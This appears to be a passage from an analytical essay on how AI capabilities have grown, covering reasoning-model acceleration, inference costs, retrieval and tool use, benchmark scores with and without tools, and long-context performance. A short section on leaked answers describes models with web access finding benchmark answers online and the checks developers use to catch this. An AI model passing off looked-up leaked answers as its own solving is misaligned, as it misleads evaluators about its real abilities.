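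Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Some curves that grow steadily steeper also predicted well, so the data don't determine the exact rate of growth.

Epoch AI updated the ECI result in September and found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for the others, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate. But the two lines overlap for less than six months, because Epoch AI treats every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Any other change that helped all leading models from 2025 onwards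 would therefore also make the reasoning line steeper.

The date of the acceleration is uncertain too. Epoch AI had earlier put it in April 2024 for the ECI, five months before the first reasoning model, and in October 2024 for METR's time horizon. The April date may partly reflect the method, because the fitted line can change slope but can't jump, so a sudden rise may force the slope to change early. Ho and colleagues, who also found a break in April, tested their method on simulated histories with no acceleration, and it wrongly detected one in 38% of them on average.

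### The exception: WeirdML

A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best, so there was no sign of acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. If the faster trend elsewhere came from reasoning models getting better at every kind of problem, WeirdML scores should have accelerated too. The test would show less of the gain if much of it came from running code, looking at the results and trying again many times, which WeirdML prevents.

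Epoch AI suggests a related explanation, that developers have not aimed their recent RL at such restricted conditions. WeirdML results can't show which explanation is right, because the benchmark limits attempts as well as tools, and its problems differ from those in the other benchmarks. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change in the trend reliably.

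The other three measures are biased in the opposite direction. They rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so progress may have accelerated less in other kinds of work.

### Different dates at OpenAI and Anthropic

nostalgebraist found that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025. This difference in timing suggests a cause within each company, such as when it began large-scale RL. A shared cause, such as better chips, would be a plausible explanation if all laboratories had sped up at once.

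OpenAI's models clearly improved faster after GPT-4o, as measured by Epoch AI's scores. They gained under 3 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 14 points in the seven months from GPT-4o to o1. Anthropic's pattern is less clear. Its models gained 15 points in the year before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 points in the seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and over 15 in the next eight months, up to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's progress was therefore already fast in 2024, and its later acceleration looks largest compared with the slower months of 2025. This makes the different dates at which the two companies' progress accelerated weaker evidence that RL was the cause.

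### Separating RL from longer answers

A developer pays for a reasoning model's RL once, but the model's longer answers add to the cost of every use. Toby Ord separated the effect of the RL from that of the longer answers by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he took to be the model it was built on.

He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, using a logarithmic scale for the tokens. The points lay close to a straight line, so each further increase of the same size in the score required multiplying the tokens by the same factor. He then read two gains off the line:

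gain from RL = reasoning model's score at the older model's answer length − older model's score

gain from longer answers = reasoning model's score at full length − its score at the older model's answer length

| Test | Gain from RL | Gain from longer answers | Longer answers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
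| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI had earlier attributed the gain between these two models about equally to RL and to longer answers. It measured the effect of RL by switching off the reasoning model's hidden reasoning, but the model still wrote about twice as many tokens as the older one. The estimate for RL therefore included some of the benefit of longer answers. Ord's comparison removes this error by using answers of equal length.

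But like Epoch AI's split, Ord's lacks the fourth run, in which the older model gives equally long answers. Without RL, a model may gain little from the extra tokens. In METR's tests, GPT-4o's time horizon levelled off at around 10 minutes however many tokens it could use, while GPT-5's exceeded two hours. Much of the gain Ord attributes to longer answers is therefore probably available only to a model that RL has taught to reason at length. His result shows which part of the gain users have to keep paying for, but it doesn't show that RL contributed little.

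The comparison also covers only one early reasoning model, so it can't show whether ten times more RL would raise the whole line, make it steeper or just extend it to longer answers.

### Is progress being bought with ever more expensive answers?

If later gains also came mainly from longer answers, cost could limit progress. Ord analysed METR's data and found moderate evidence that the cost of AI systems, per hour of human work replaced, was rising exponentially.

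Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that costs can rise because a system is doing larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or because it costs more relative to a person doing the same job. Only the second brings AI closer to being too expensive to use. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 probably involved larger jobs at a similar relative cost, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

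A more detailed analysis on Redwood Research's blog tested the idea on METR's tasks. Successful attempts at tasks near each model's time horizon typically cost about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend from one model to the next. The analysis then counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of human pay. Even when that fraction was 1/32, the time horizon doubled about every three months, much as it did with no cost limit.

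The analysis also gives a reason for the disagreement, which is that Ord's method overstates the cost of a typical hour. Ord divided the budget per task at which a model approaches its full time horizon by the length of that horizon, but this budget has to cover successes on much longer tasks, which help to set the horizon. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method would use a budget of more than $10.

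Redwood Research has the stronger case on whether recent progress depends on AI becoming more expensive relative to people. Its figures also have weaknesses, since it estimates costs from list prices, focuses on successful attempts and compares models that METR ran in different harnesses. Because the figures are in dollars, a flat cost ratio doesn't rule out a large contribution from inference compute. If the price of computation falls, a system can use more of it per task at the same cost. The replies also don't refute Ord's token comparison. Longer answers can account for most of the first jump to reasoning models even if later models have extended their time horizons without costing a larger share of what a human would.

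### Changes that arrive together

None of these regressions can isolate the effects of longer context, new modalities or tools. In the formula at the start of this section, b contains every improvement except training compute. It can include better agent software, because Ho and colleagues took many of their benchmark scores from outside sources that did not run all models in the same harness.

Adding these components to the formula wouldn't show how much each one contributes. Suppose context windows and RL compute both double every year, and scores rise by 10 points a year. A formula that attributes all 10 points to RL will fit as well as one that attributes 5 to each, or all 10 to context. Adding more models helps only if some have one change without the other, but the leading laboratories tend to adopt the same changes within months of each other. Epoch AI's September trends are based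 on just 13 leading reasoning models and 10 others.

Ho and colleagues found that on GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than their overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. This suggests that Google put more effort into images and Anthropic more into code. But the data can't show whether training on images made Gemini better at anything else, because they include no version of Gemini trained without images.

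## Tests with and without search, databases and other tools

Unlike those regressions, a direct test can isolate a tool's effect, because tools are easy to remove. An evaluator can give one model the same questions with search on and then off. Developers now publish such pairs of scores for many models, and academic groups have also varied the size of the database a model can search.

### How tool calls and retrieval work

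The harness puts a description of each tool, with its name and the inputs it takes, into the context before the user's question. If the user asks for 48,271 × 9,366, the model writes a one-line Python program in the set format and stops. The harness detects the format, runs the program and adds the result, 452,106,186, to the context. The model then continues from this longer text, either with an answer or with another tool request. Its parameters stay the same throughout.

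OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose parameters anyone can download. In post-training, OpenAI taught them to search and open web pages with a browser, run code in a Python environment, and call any function that a developer describes in the prompt. It also trained them to work without these tools when the instructions leave them out, so the models are suitable for comparing performance with and without tools.

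Retrieval from a database usually works by comparing vectors. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a database of 380 billion words and cut it into 1.9 billion passages of 256 words. A small network, the encoder E, turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the encoder does the same to the question, and the software ranks the passages by

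score = E(question) · E(passage)

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The best 3 or 10 passages go into the context ahead of the question. Holding all the vectors in memory would take more than 5 terabytes, so the software first searches a compressed index for some hundreds of candidates and then ranks those again with more exact vectors from disk.

### Databases in place of parameters

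DeepMind's RETRO experiment made retrieval look like a rival to scaling. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues wanted to separate the extra computation a bigger network provides from the extra text it memorises. RETRO cuts its input into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it fetches similar passages from a text database, along with the text that followed them. Extra layers in the network process these passages while it predicts the next chunk.

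RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters and a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, predicted text better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion) on most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of texts. Across models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, the database helped about as much as having ten times as many parameters, and the benefit did not shrink as the models grew. RETRO answered 45.5% of the questions in Natural Questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without a database. This comparison isolates the effect of retrieval much better than comparing Chinchilla with another group's retrieval system does.

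The gain varied widely with the type of text. RETRO did no better than the ordinary model on mathematics problems or technical chat logs, where similar passages are of little use. It did best on Wikipedia-like text, partly by copying. On one set of Wikipedia articles, the ordinary model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 21.5. Retrieval from Wikipedia cut it to 18.5, and retrieval from the full database cut it to 3.2, partly because the database still contained overlapping text that the filters had missed. But RETRO also beat the ordinary model on articles written or heavily edited after the team collected its data, so copying explains only part of the gain.

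RETRO needed a special network, whereas most products use the simpler method of putting retrieved passages into the context of an ordinary model. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this simpler method with a database of 1.4 trillion tokens. The database raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. On both tests, the model with the database beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without one. On MMLU, the smaller model's score rose only from 45.8% to 49.3%, and it did not beat the larger model.

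Building a database also takes little computation. Each passage goes through the encoder once, and Shao and colleagues' encoder had only 177 million parameters. At about two operations per parameter per token, encoding the whole database takes 5 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of what Chinchilla's training took. Retrieval adds computation when the model is used, because it has to read the extra passages for every question.

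Shao and colleagues also compared two model families, Pythia and the better-trained OLMo. With the database, both did about equally well on trivia for the same training compute, because the model only had to find the answer in the passage. On MMLU and a test of medical questions, Pythia scored close to chance even with 12 billion parameters and the database, while OLMo improved on both. So a weak model can copy a fact from a passage, but the ability to reason with the passage has to come from training.

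### Dividing a budget between training and retrieval

A model can train on text and also look it up later, so a developer who replaces some parameters with a database does not have to divide the text strictly between the two uses. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, trained five models and then let each search its own training data. The last column of the table gives the compute-equivalent gain from retrieval.

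| Training compute (operations) | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10^21 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 1.9 × 10^22 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 7.0 × 10^22 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 1.7 × 10^23 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 7.3 × 10^23 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

Models evidently don't learn much of the content in their pretraining text, or at least can't recall it. The benefit of retrieval shrinks with scale, from 12 points to under 6, and it also shrinks when measured in log-odds. The largest of these models used only slightly more compute than Chinchilla, so the factor for a leading model of 2026 could be even lower. Retrieval helps far more with rare facts. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 1.5% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without retrieval and 74% with it.

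Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, looked for a scaling law that includes the database. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, gave them databases of different sizes, and fitted

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10^9)^−δ × (D/10N)^−ζ × log(1 + ηR/10^9)

L is the loss on the correct answer, and P(N, D) is a scaling law for N parameters and D training tokens, in the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues'. The rest of the formula is the gain from a database of R tokens. If δ and ζ are positive, as they were on seven of nine tests, the gain is larger for small models and for models trained on few tokens per parameter.

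A database with only one token per parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain in the experiments. For a 3-billion-parameter model with Chinchilla's 20 training tokens per parameter, that means 3 billion tokens to search and 60 billion to train on. Below about 5 training tokens per parameter, adding text to the training data helped more than adding it to the database. Above that, each token in the database replaced several training tokens.

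This seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues, who saw no levelling off at 1.4 trillion tokens. But the formula has no ceiling either, since the gain grows with the logarithm of R. With the fitted constants, a database of 1.4 trillion tokens would help a 1-billion-parameter model about 1.5 times as much as one of 1 billion tokens. Singh and colleagues' largest database had only 20 billion tokens, so this is a large extrapolation. Searching text the model had already been trained on kept 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching new text, in line with Fang and colleagues' result.

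Whether larger models gain more or less from retrieval depends on the measure. Small models gained more in the probability they gave to the correct answer. But on multiple-choice tests, larger and better-trained models generally gained more in accuracy, because retrieval did more to raise the right option above the wrong ones. Fang and colleagues found that accuracy gains shrank with scale, but most of their models were much larger and had less room to improve on MMLU. There is therefore no single exchange rate between parameters and database tokens.

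A third arrangement builds the lookup into the network. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, studied mixture-of-experts models, which leave some parameters unused for any given token. They reassigned some of those parameters to a table indexed by the last few tokens. With total parameters and compute fixed, the loss was lowest when the table had 20% to 25% of the unused parameters. A 27-billion-parameter version gained 3.4 points on MMLU and 5.0 on a set of reasoning tasks. The researchers attribute the gains to early layers no longer having to piece together names and set phrases, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. However, the table is part of the trained model, so users can't add new information to it as they could to a text database.

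### Published scores with and without tools

Most of these academic models are small. For leading models, the best series of paired scores comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic subjects. Runs with tools usually allow web search and code. The table combines the developers' reported figures, taken from the model card for gpt-oss, R&D World (2026) for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, CodingFleet for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Vellum for the other three models.

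| Model | HLE without tools | HLE with tools | Gain in points | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 17.3% | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.9% | 19.0% | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
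| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 1.2 |

The number of points gained from tools grows from weak models to middling ones, then shrinks among the strongest. The factor by which tools multiply the odds of a correct answer also shrinks among the strongest models. Between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, the score without tools rose by 4.1 points and the score with tools by only 0.3. The interaction in the four-run design is therefore −3.8 points, so nearly all of the model's improvement replaced something that tools had been supplying. With 2,500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the exact size of the interaction is uncertain.

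The score with tools could be staying near 65% for several reasons. The newer model may already know what the older one had to look up. The remaining questions may be ones that searching can't help with, including any whose official answer is wrong. Developers may also have tightened their safeguards against leaked answers. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's score with tools (57.2%) but not without them, so it doesn't help decide between these explanations.

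The results are different in mathematics and programming. OpenAI tested both gpt-oss models at three levels of reasoning effort, with and without tools. For AIME 2025, a set of American mathematics competition problems, the useful tool was Python. For Codeforces, a programming contest site that gives competitors chess-style ratings, the tool was a terminal for running code.

| Model and effort | AIME 2025, without → with tools | Codeforces rating, without → with tools |
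|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 37.1% → 57.5% | 1366 → 1251 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 72.1% → 90.4% | 1998 → 2064 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 91.7% → 98.7% | 2230 → 2516 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 50.4% → 72.9% | 1595 → 1653 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 80.0% → 91.6% | 2205 → 2365 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 92.5% → 97.9% | 2463 → 2622 |

On AIME, Python raised the larger model's score by 22.5 points at low effort and by 5.4 at high effort, where only 7.5 points were left to gain. Measured by the odds of success, Python helped more at high effort, multiplying them by 3.8 compared with 2.6 at low effort. The Codeforces rating has no maximum, so gains on it are not capped. The terminal lowered the smaller model's Codeforces rating by 115 points at low effort and raised it by 286 at high effort. A model that reasons for longer can write a test, read the error and correct its program, whereas one that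 answers quickly may only lose time.

AIME can no longer show much about the benefit of tools. GPT-5 scored 94.6% without them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), which leaves at most 5.4 points for Python to add. On GPQA Diamond, whose questions are hard for non-experts even with web search, tools added 0.8 points to gpt-oss-120b's score at high effort and 2.7 to gpt-oss-20b's.

### Why a browser alone adds little

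BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI released in April 2025, provides the clearest example of a tool that needs a suitable model. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), people wrote each of its 1,266 questions by starting with a fact and working backwards to a question that combines several loose clues, so that the answer is short and easy to check but takes many searches to find. People attempted 1,255 of the questions and solved only 29.2% of them within two hours.

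Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that, at the benchmark's launch, GPT-4o scored close to zero and hardly improved with a browser, the reasoning model o1 scored nearly 10% without one, and OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, scored 51.5%. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), Deep Research ran on an early version of o3 optimised for browsing. OpenAI had trained it by RL on real tasks that needed a browser and Python.

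GPT-4o could search and read pages, but it did not usually try a second query after the first failed, notice when a candidate met three clues but not the fourth, or continue searching through dozens of pages. Reinforcement learning can teach these behaviors because a program can check the short final answer and reward whatever sequence of searches led to a correct one.

GPT-4o scored low on BrowseComp partly because the question writers kept only questions it had failed to answer, both with and without browsing. They also removed questions that o1 or an early version of Deep Research could answer, so the filter doesn't explain why those two did better. Because of the filter, BrowseComp can't measure how much a browser helps GPT-4o on ordinary questions. On SimpleQA, where one search is often enough, GPT-4o with browsing already scored so well that OpenAI considered the test saturated. A model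 that hasn't been trained to browse therefore gains a lot from a browser when the answer is on the first page it opens, but very little when it has to plan the search.

The launch results also do not show which part of Deep Research's training mattered. It differed from GPT-4o in its pretrained model, its training in reasoning and in browsing, and the length of its runs. The published results include no run of Deep Research without a browser, so the four-run calculation is impossible. The o1 result suggests that reasoning alone added several points and that most of the remaining gain required reasoning and browsing together.

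Scores have since risen towards the maximum. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* lists GPT-5 at 54.9% in late 2025. GPT-5.5 reached 84.4% in spring 2026 and GPT-6 Astra 91.5% in the autumn. These scores have no matching runs without a browser. Even if GPT-6 Astra could answer 30% of the questions without one, which is a generous guess, the browser would be adding about 60 points, compared with almost nothing for GPT-4o. The gain from tools on this kind of task has therefore become much larger as models improved, while on HLE it has recently shrunk. HLE mostly tests expert knowledge and reasoning, which training can put into the model. Answering BrowseComp questions requires obscure combinations of facts, and better training mainly makes the model better at looking for them.

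### Leaked answers

Questions and answers from popular benchmarks appear on websites and in papers, so a model with web access may find them and score well without solving the problems. A model that searches a database can find them too. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU's questions and 32.0% of those in MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, in common open pretraining datasets.

They then removed the retrieved documents that overlapped with the questions. The gain on MMLU stayed almost the same, while the gain on MATH-500 fell noticeably but remained substantial. Shao and colleagues used a stricter filter, discarding every document that shared a run of more than eight words with the answer. This made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text but hardly changed its score on Natural Questions. Leakage is therefore a serious problem for claims about loss, including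 RETRO's, and a smaller one for claims about answering questions.

Measurements for the live web are harder to find. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known pages that discuss the exam, had another Claude model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had taken it from such a page. The notes don't give the number of cases caught. Undetected leaks would have had to supply about 200 of the 2,500 answers to explain the whole 7.9-point gain, which seems unlikely after such a review. They could easily explain a difference of one or two points between models.

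Leaks can also make tools look less useful than they are. If HLE questions and their answers have entered the training data of newer models, those models will score higher without tools, and search will raise their scores less. This could explain some of the drop from 7.9 to 4.1 points.

### Extra tokens

Tool runs also tend to use more computation. For HLE, Anthropic allowed Mythos Preview up to 3 million tokens per question in its tool runs, with the harness shortening the context every 50,000 tokens. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from search. This explanation is plausible in mathematics, where gpt-oss-120b gained more on AIME from moving from low to high effort without tools (50.4% to 92.5%) than from adding Python at low effort (50.4% to 72.9%).

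Fang and colleagues ran the comparison needed to test this objection. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model extra computation (repeated attempts and a majority vote), then retrieval, then both.

| | Neither | Majority vote | Retrieval | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 81.0% | −0.4 points |
| MATH-500 | 48.7% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 64.3% | +0.3 points |

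The interaction is nearly zero on both tests, so retrieval added something that more attempts did not. This result comes from one small model with a simple form of retrieval, and the retrieval runs still gave the model more text to read. Agents that search for hours may behave differently. R&D World reports that having several agents work together, with no new tool, raised BrowseComp scores from 88.0% to 93.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and from 84.3% to 88.5% for Opus 4.8. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) cut BrowseComp to 120 questions for academic use because the full test costs so much to run.

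Larger token budgets explain only part of the progress in browsing. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard, notes that Mythos Preview scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 with about a fifth of the tokens. The newer model needed fewer searches or wasted fewer of them, an improvement that only a test with tools would reveal.

### Tests that require tools

On some benchmarks, a large gain from tools is inevitable. Llama's rise from 1.5% to 74% on SimpleQA depends as much on how many obscure facts the test contains as on how good the retrieval is. An average over several benchmarks is arbitrary in the same way, since adding another browsing test raises the apparent contribution of tools and adding more physics problems lowers it.

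OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement warned readers not to compare AIME scores obtained with tools directly with scores from models that had none. The warning is right for ranking models, but a user who always has search cares about the score with tools, and a forecaster needs both. The score without tools shows what the model can do from training alone, and the gap between the two scores shows how much performance would be lost if a website blocked the agent or a company kept its data offline. To weight the gaps properly, a forecaster would have to know how often real requests resemble BrowseComp, HLE or AIME, which benchmark scores don't measure.

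## Tests of longer context

Retrieval gives a model a few passages at a time and may leave out the relevant one. With a long enough context window, the model can process a whole contract or codebase instead. For years this was impractical because the computation required grows faster than the length of the input.

### Why long inputs are expensive

A transformer connects the tokens in its context through *attention*. In each attention layer, every token gets a query, a key and a value, which are lists of d numbers. To process a token, the layer multiplies its query q by the key kᵢ of each token so far, and mixes their values vᵢ according to the results:

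output = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to e^(q·kᵢ/√d) and the wᵢ add up to 1

An input of n tokens needs about n²/2 of these comparisons, which is 32 million for 8,000 tokens and 500 billion for 1 million tokens. An input 125 times as long therefore needs over 15,000 times as many comparisons.

The keys and values also fill memory, because the computer stores them for every token to avoid recalculating them at each step. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers. Each contains 64 *heads*, which compare tokens in different ways, and d is 64. At 2 bytes per number, one conversation takes up

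memory = 2 × layers × sets of keys and values per layer × 64 × 2 bytes × tokens

where the first 2 counts keys and values separately. The table applies this to the model's actual design and to two more wasteful versions. The figures for 1 million tokens are hypothetical, since the model's window ends at 131,072.

| Design | 8,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each head has its own keys and values | 4.7 GB | 590 GB |
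| Groups of eight heads share them | 0.6 GB | 74 GB |
| Sharing, and half the layers cover only the latest 128 tokens (actual design) | 0.3 GB | 37 GB |

OpenAI made the model small enough to run on one 80 GB chip, and its parameters take up about 65 GB. Without the two savings, a conversation of 1 million tokens would need another eight chips. But sharing doesn't reduce the number of comparisons. Even in the actual design, attention for the millionth token would take about 295 billion operations, compared with 10 billion for the rest of the network.

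*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by a self-described non-expert, describes how attention heads came to share keys and values. In multi-query attention (MQA), introduced in 2019, all heads in a layer share one set, which made longer context windows practical but worsened the models' performance. Grouped-query attention (GQA), which gpt-oss uses, and multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores compressed keys and values, recovered most of the loss while keeping memory use low.

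Another obstacle was how models encode a token's position. Many rotate the token's queries and keys by an angle that depends on its position. If the training texts are short, tokens that are very far apart produce combinations of angles that did not occur in training. A method called YaRN rescales the rotations so that the angles for long distances are closer to those seen in training, and the model then needs far less training on long texts. OpenAI used YaRN to extend the context window of gpt-oss.

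The essay calls these methods probably very important, but its author could not find a figure for how much they contribute. The estimates of software progress discussed earlier may leave out most of that contribution, because a method that makes long inputs practical doesn't necessarily lower the loss on short ones.

### Advertised and usable length

In 2020, GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or about three pages. The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of 8,192 tokens in 2023. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of 1 million tokens for that model, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the same for its successor. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's model, with up to 922,000 of them for input.

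Context windows have grown about 500-fold since GPT-3, but most of that growth came early. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Google had already reported a window of several million tokens for Gemini in 2024. The largest windows have hardly grown since, while scores on the capability indexes rose quickly, so window size can't explain much of the recent progress.

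Filling a context window is also expensive. According to TrustList, OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole input once it exceeds 272,000 tokens. An input of 272,000 tokens therefore costs $2.18, and one of 922,000 tokens costs $14.75.

A model's advertised context window is only the amount of text it accepts. The first tests of whether models could use that much text hid one sentence, the "needle", among many unrelated essays. *Lost in the Middle*, an early study by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models had the most trouble with evidence near the middle of the input. RULER, a benchmark from 2024, added tasks that require several pieces of evidence, such as following a value through a chain of variables. Models that reliably found single needles often did much worse on these tasks. Researchers usually assumed that models failed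 because they didn't find the right passage, and that a model that did find it would use it as well as in a short prompt.

### Accuracy falls even when the model finds the passage

Du, Tian and colleagues tested that assumption with short problems that models could already solve. They put the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end, and essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure.

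When given inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) recited 970 of 1,000 problems from the MMLU benchmark perfectly, as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them was 24 points lower. On a task that gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three, its accuracy fell from 96% to about 37% when the input reached about 7,000 tokens, although its context window is 128,000 tokens.

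The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with spaces. Accuracy still fell by at least 7 points at 30,000 tokens on every task. The researchers then masked the filler, so that the model attended only to the facts and the question. These were the same as in the short version but further apart.

| Task | Llama 3.1, no filler | Llama 3.1, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
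|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Since the masked tokens could not distract the models, the distance itself must have caused the drop. The researchers connect the drop with earlier findings that training leaves models biased towards certain positions. But distance isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by up to 20 points when they put 30,000 spaces before the facts and kept the question right after them.

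Both of these models are small, and thousands of blank spaces are an unusual input. Larger models did better in the version with spaces. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths at 30,000 tokens and 1 point on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths. It therefore seems that better training can reduce the weakness.

Software can also reduce the loss from longer inputs. The researchers had Mistral first recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised its score on school maths by 31 points, from 35.5% to 66.7%, compared with a gain of only 6 points on the short version. So Mistral could recover most of what it lost to length without any change to the model, as long as it could find the facts.

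### The newest models

Developers now report results on harder search tests. In MRCR v2, a long text contains several similar passages, and the model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the third poem on some subject. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8% with eight such passages in 512,000 to 1 million tokens. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100% and Sol 91.5%. The news site Aigazine reports 78.3% at 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 18.5% for an earlier version that it doesn't clearly identify.

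Both OpenAI models accepted inputs of up to 1 million tokens, so the 22-point gain came from better use of the same length. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about new models, wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the lasting problems of long context. That is plausible for finding passages but less so for reasoning over them.

GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between points. In one version, the model has to name every point that links directly to a given one. In the other, known as BFS, it has to follow links outwards from a starting point, step by step. The scores, called F1, run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missing and wrong answers. Agentpedia took these from Anthropic's system card:

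| GraphWalks, BFS version | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

On the easier version, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at 1 million tokens. The number of steps thus matters as much as the length.

Mythos 5 seems to be a better reasoner at any length, with little sign of a separate improvement in handling long inputs. Its F1 score rose more on the longer inputs (11.3 points) than on the shorter ones (5.2), but the gains are almost equal in log-odds (0.59 and 0.52), treating F1 as a success rate. Quadrupling the length also lowers both models' scores by about the same amount, roughly one unit of log-odds.

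Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) argue in *Recursive Language Models* that the length of text a model can use depends on the task, because tasks differ in how much work each extra line adds. Finding one fact hidden in a text takes about the same reasoning however long the text is. In OOLONG, a test in which the model has to classify nearly every entry in a list and count the results, the work grows in proportion to the length. In their own variant, OOLONG-Pairs, the model has to consider nearly every pair of entries, so the work grows with the square of the length. GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens, scored 44.0 on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000.

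### What a long window makes possible

The clearest case of a new ability is learning from material in the prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated large compute-equivalent gains from including just a few solved examples, and a long window has room for hundreds or thousands. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 described a test of translation from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Given a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences, the model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all of the benefit from such a book came from its translated examples rather than its grammatical explanations. Training the model on the examples could have had a similar effect, but a user can add them to a long prompt in minutes without changing the model.

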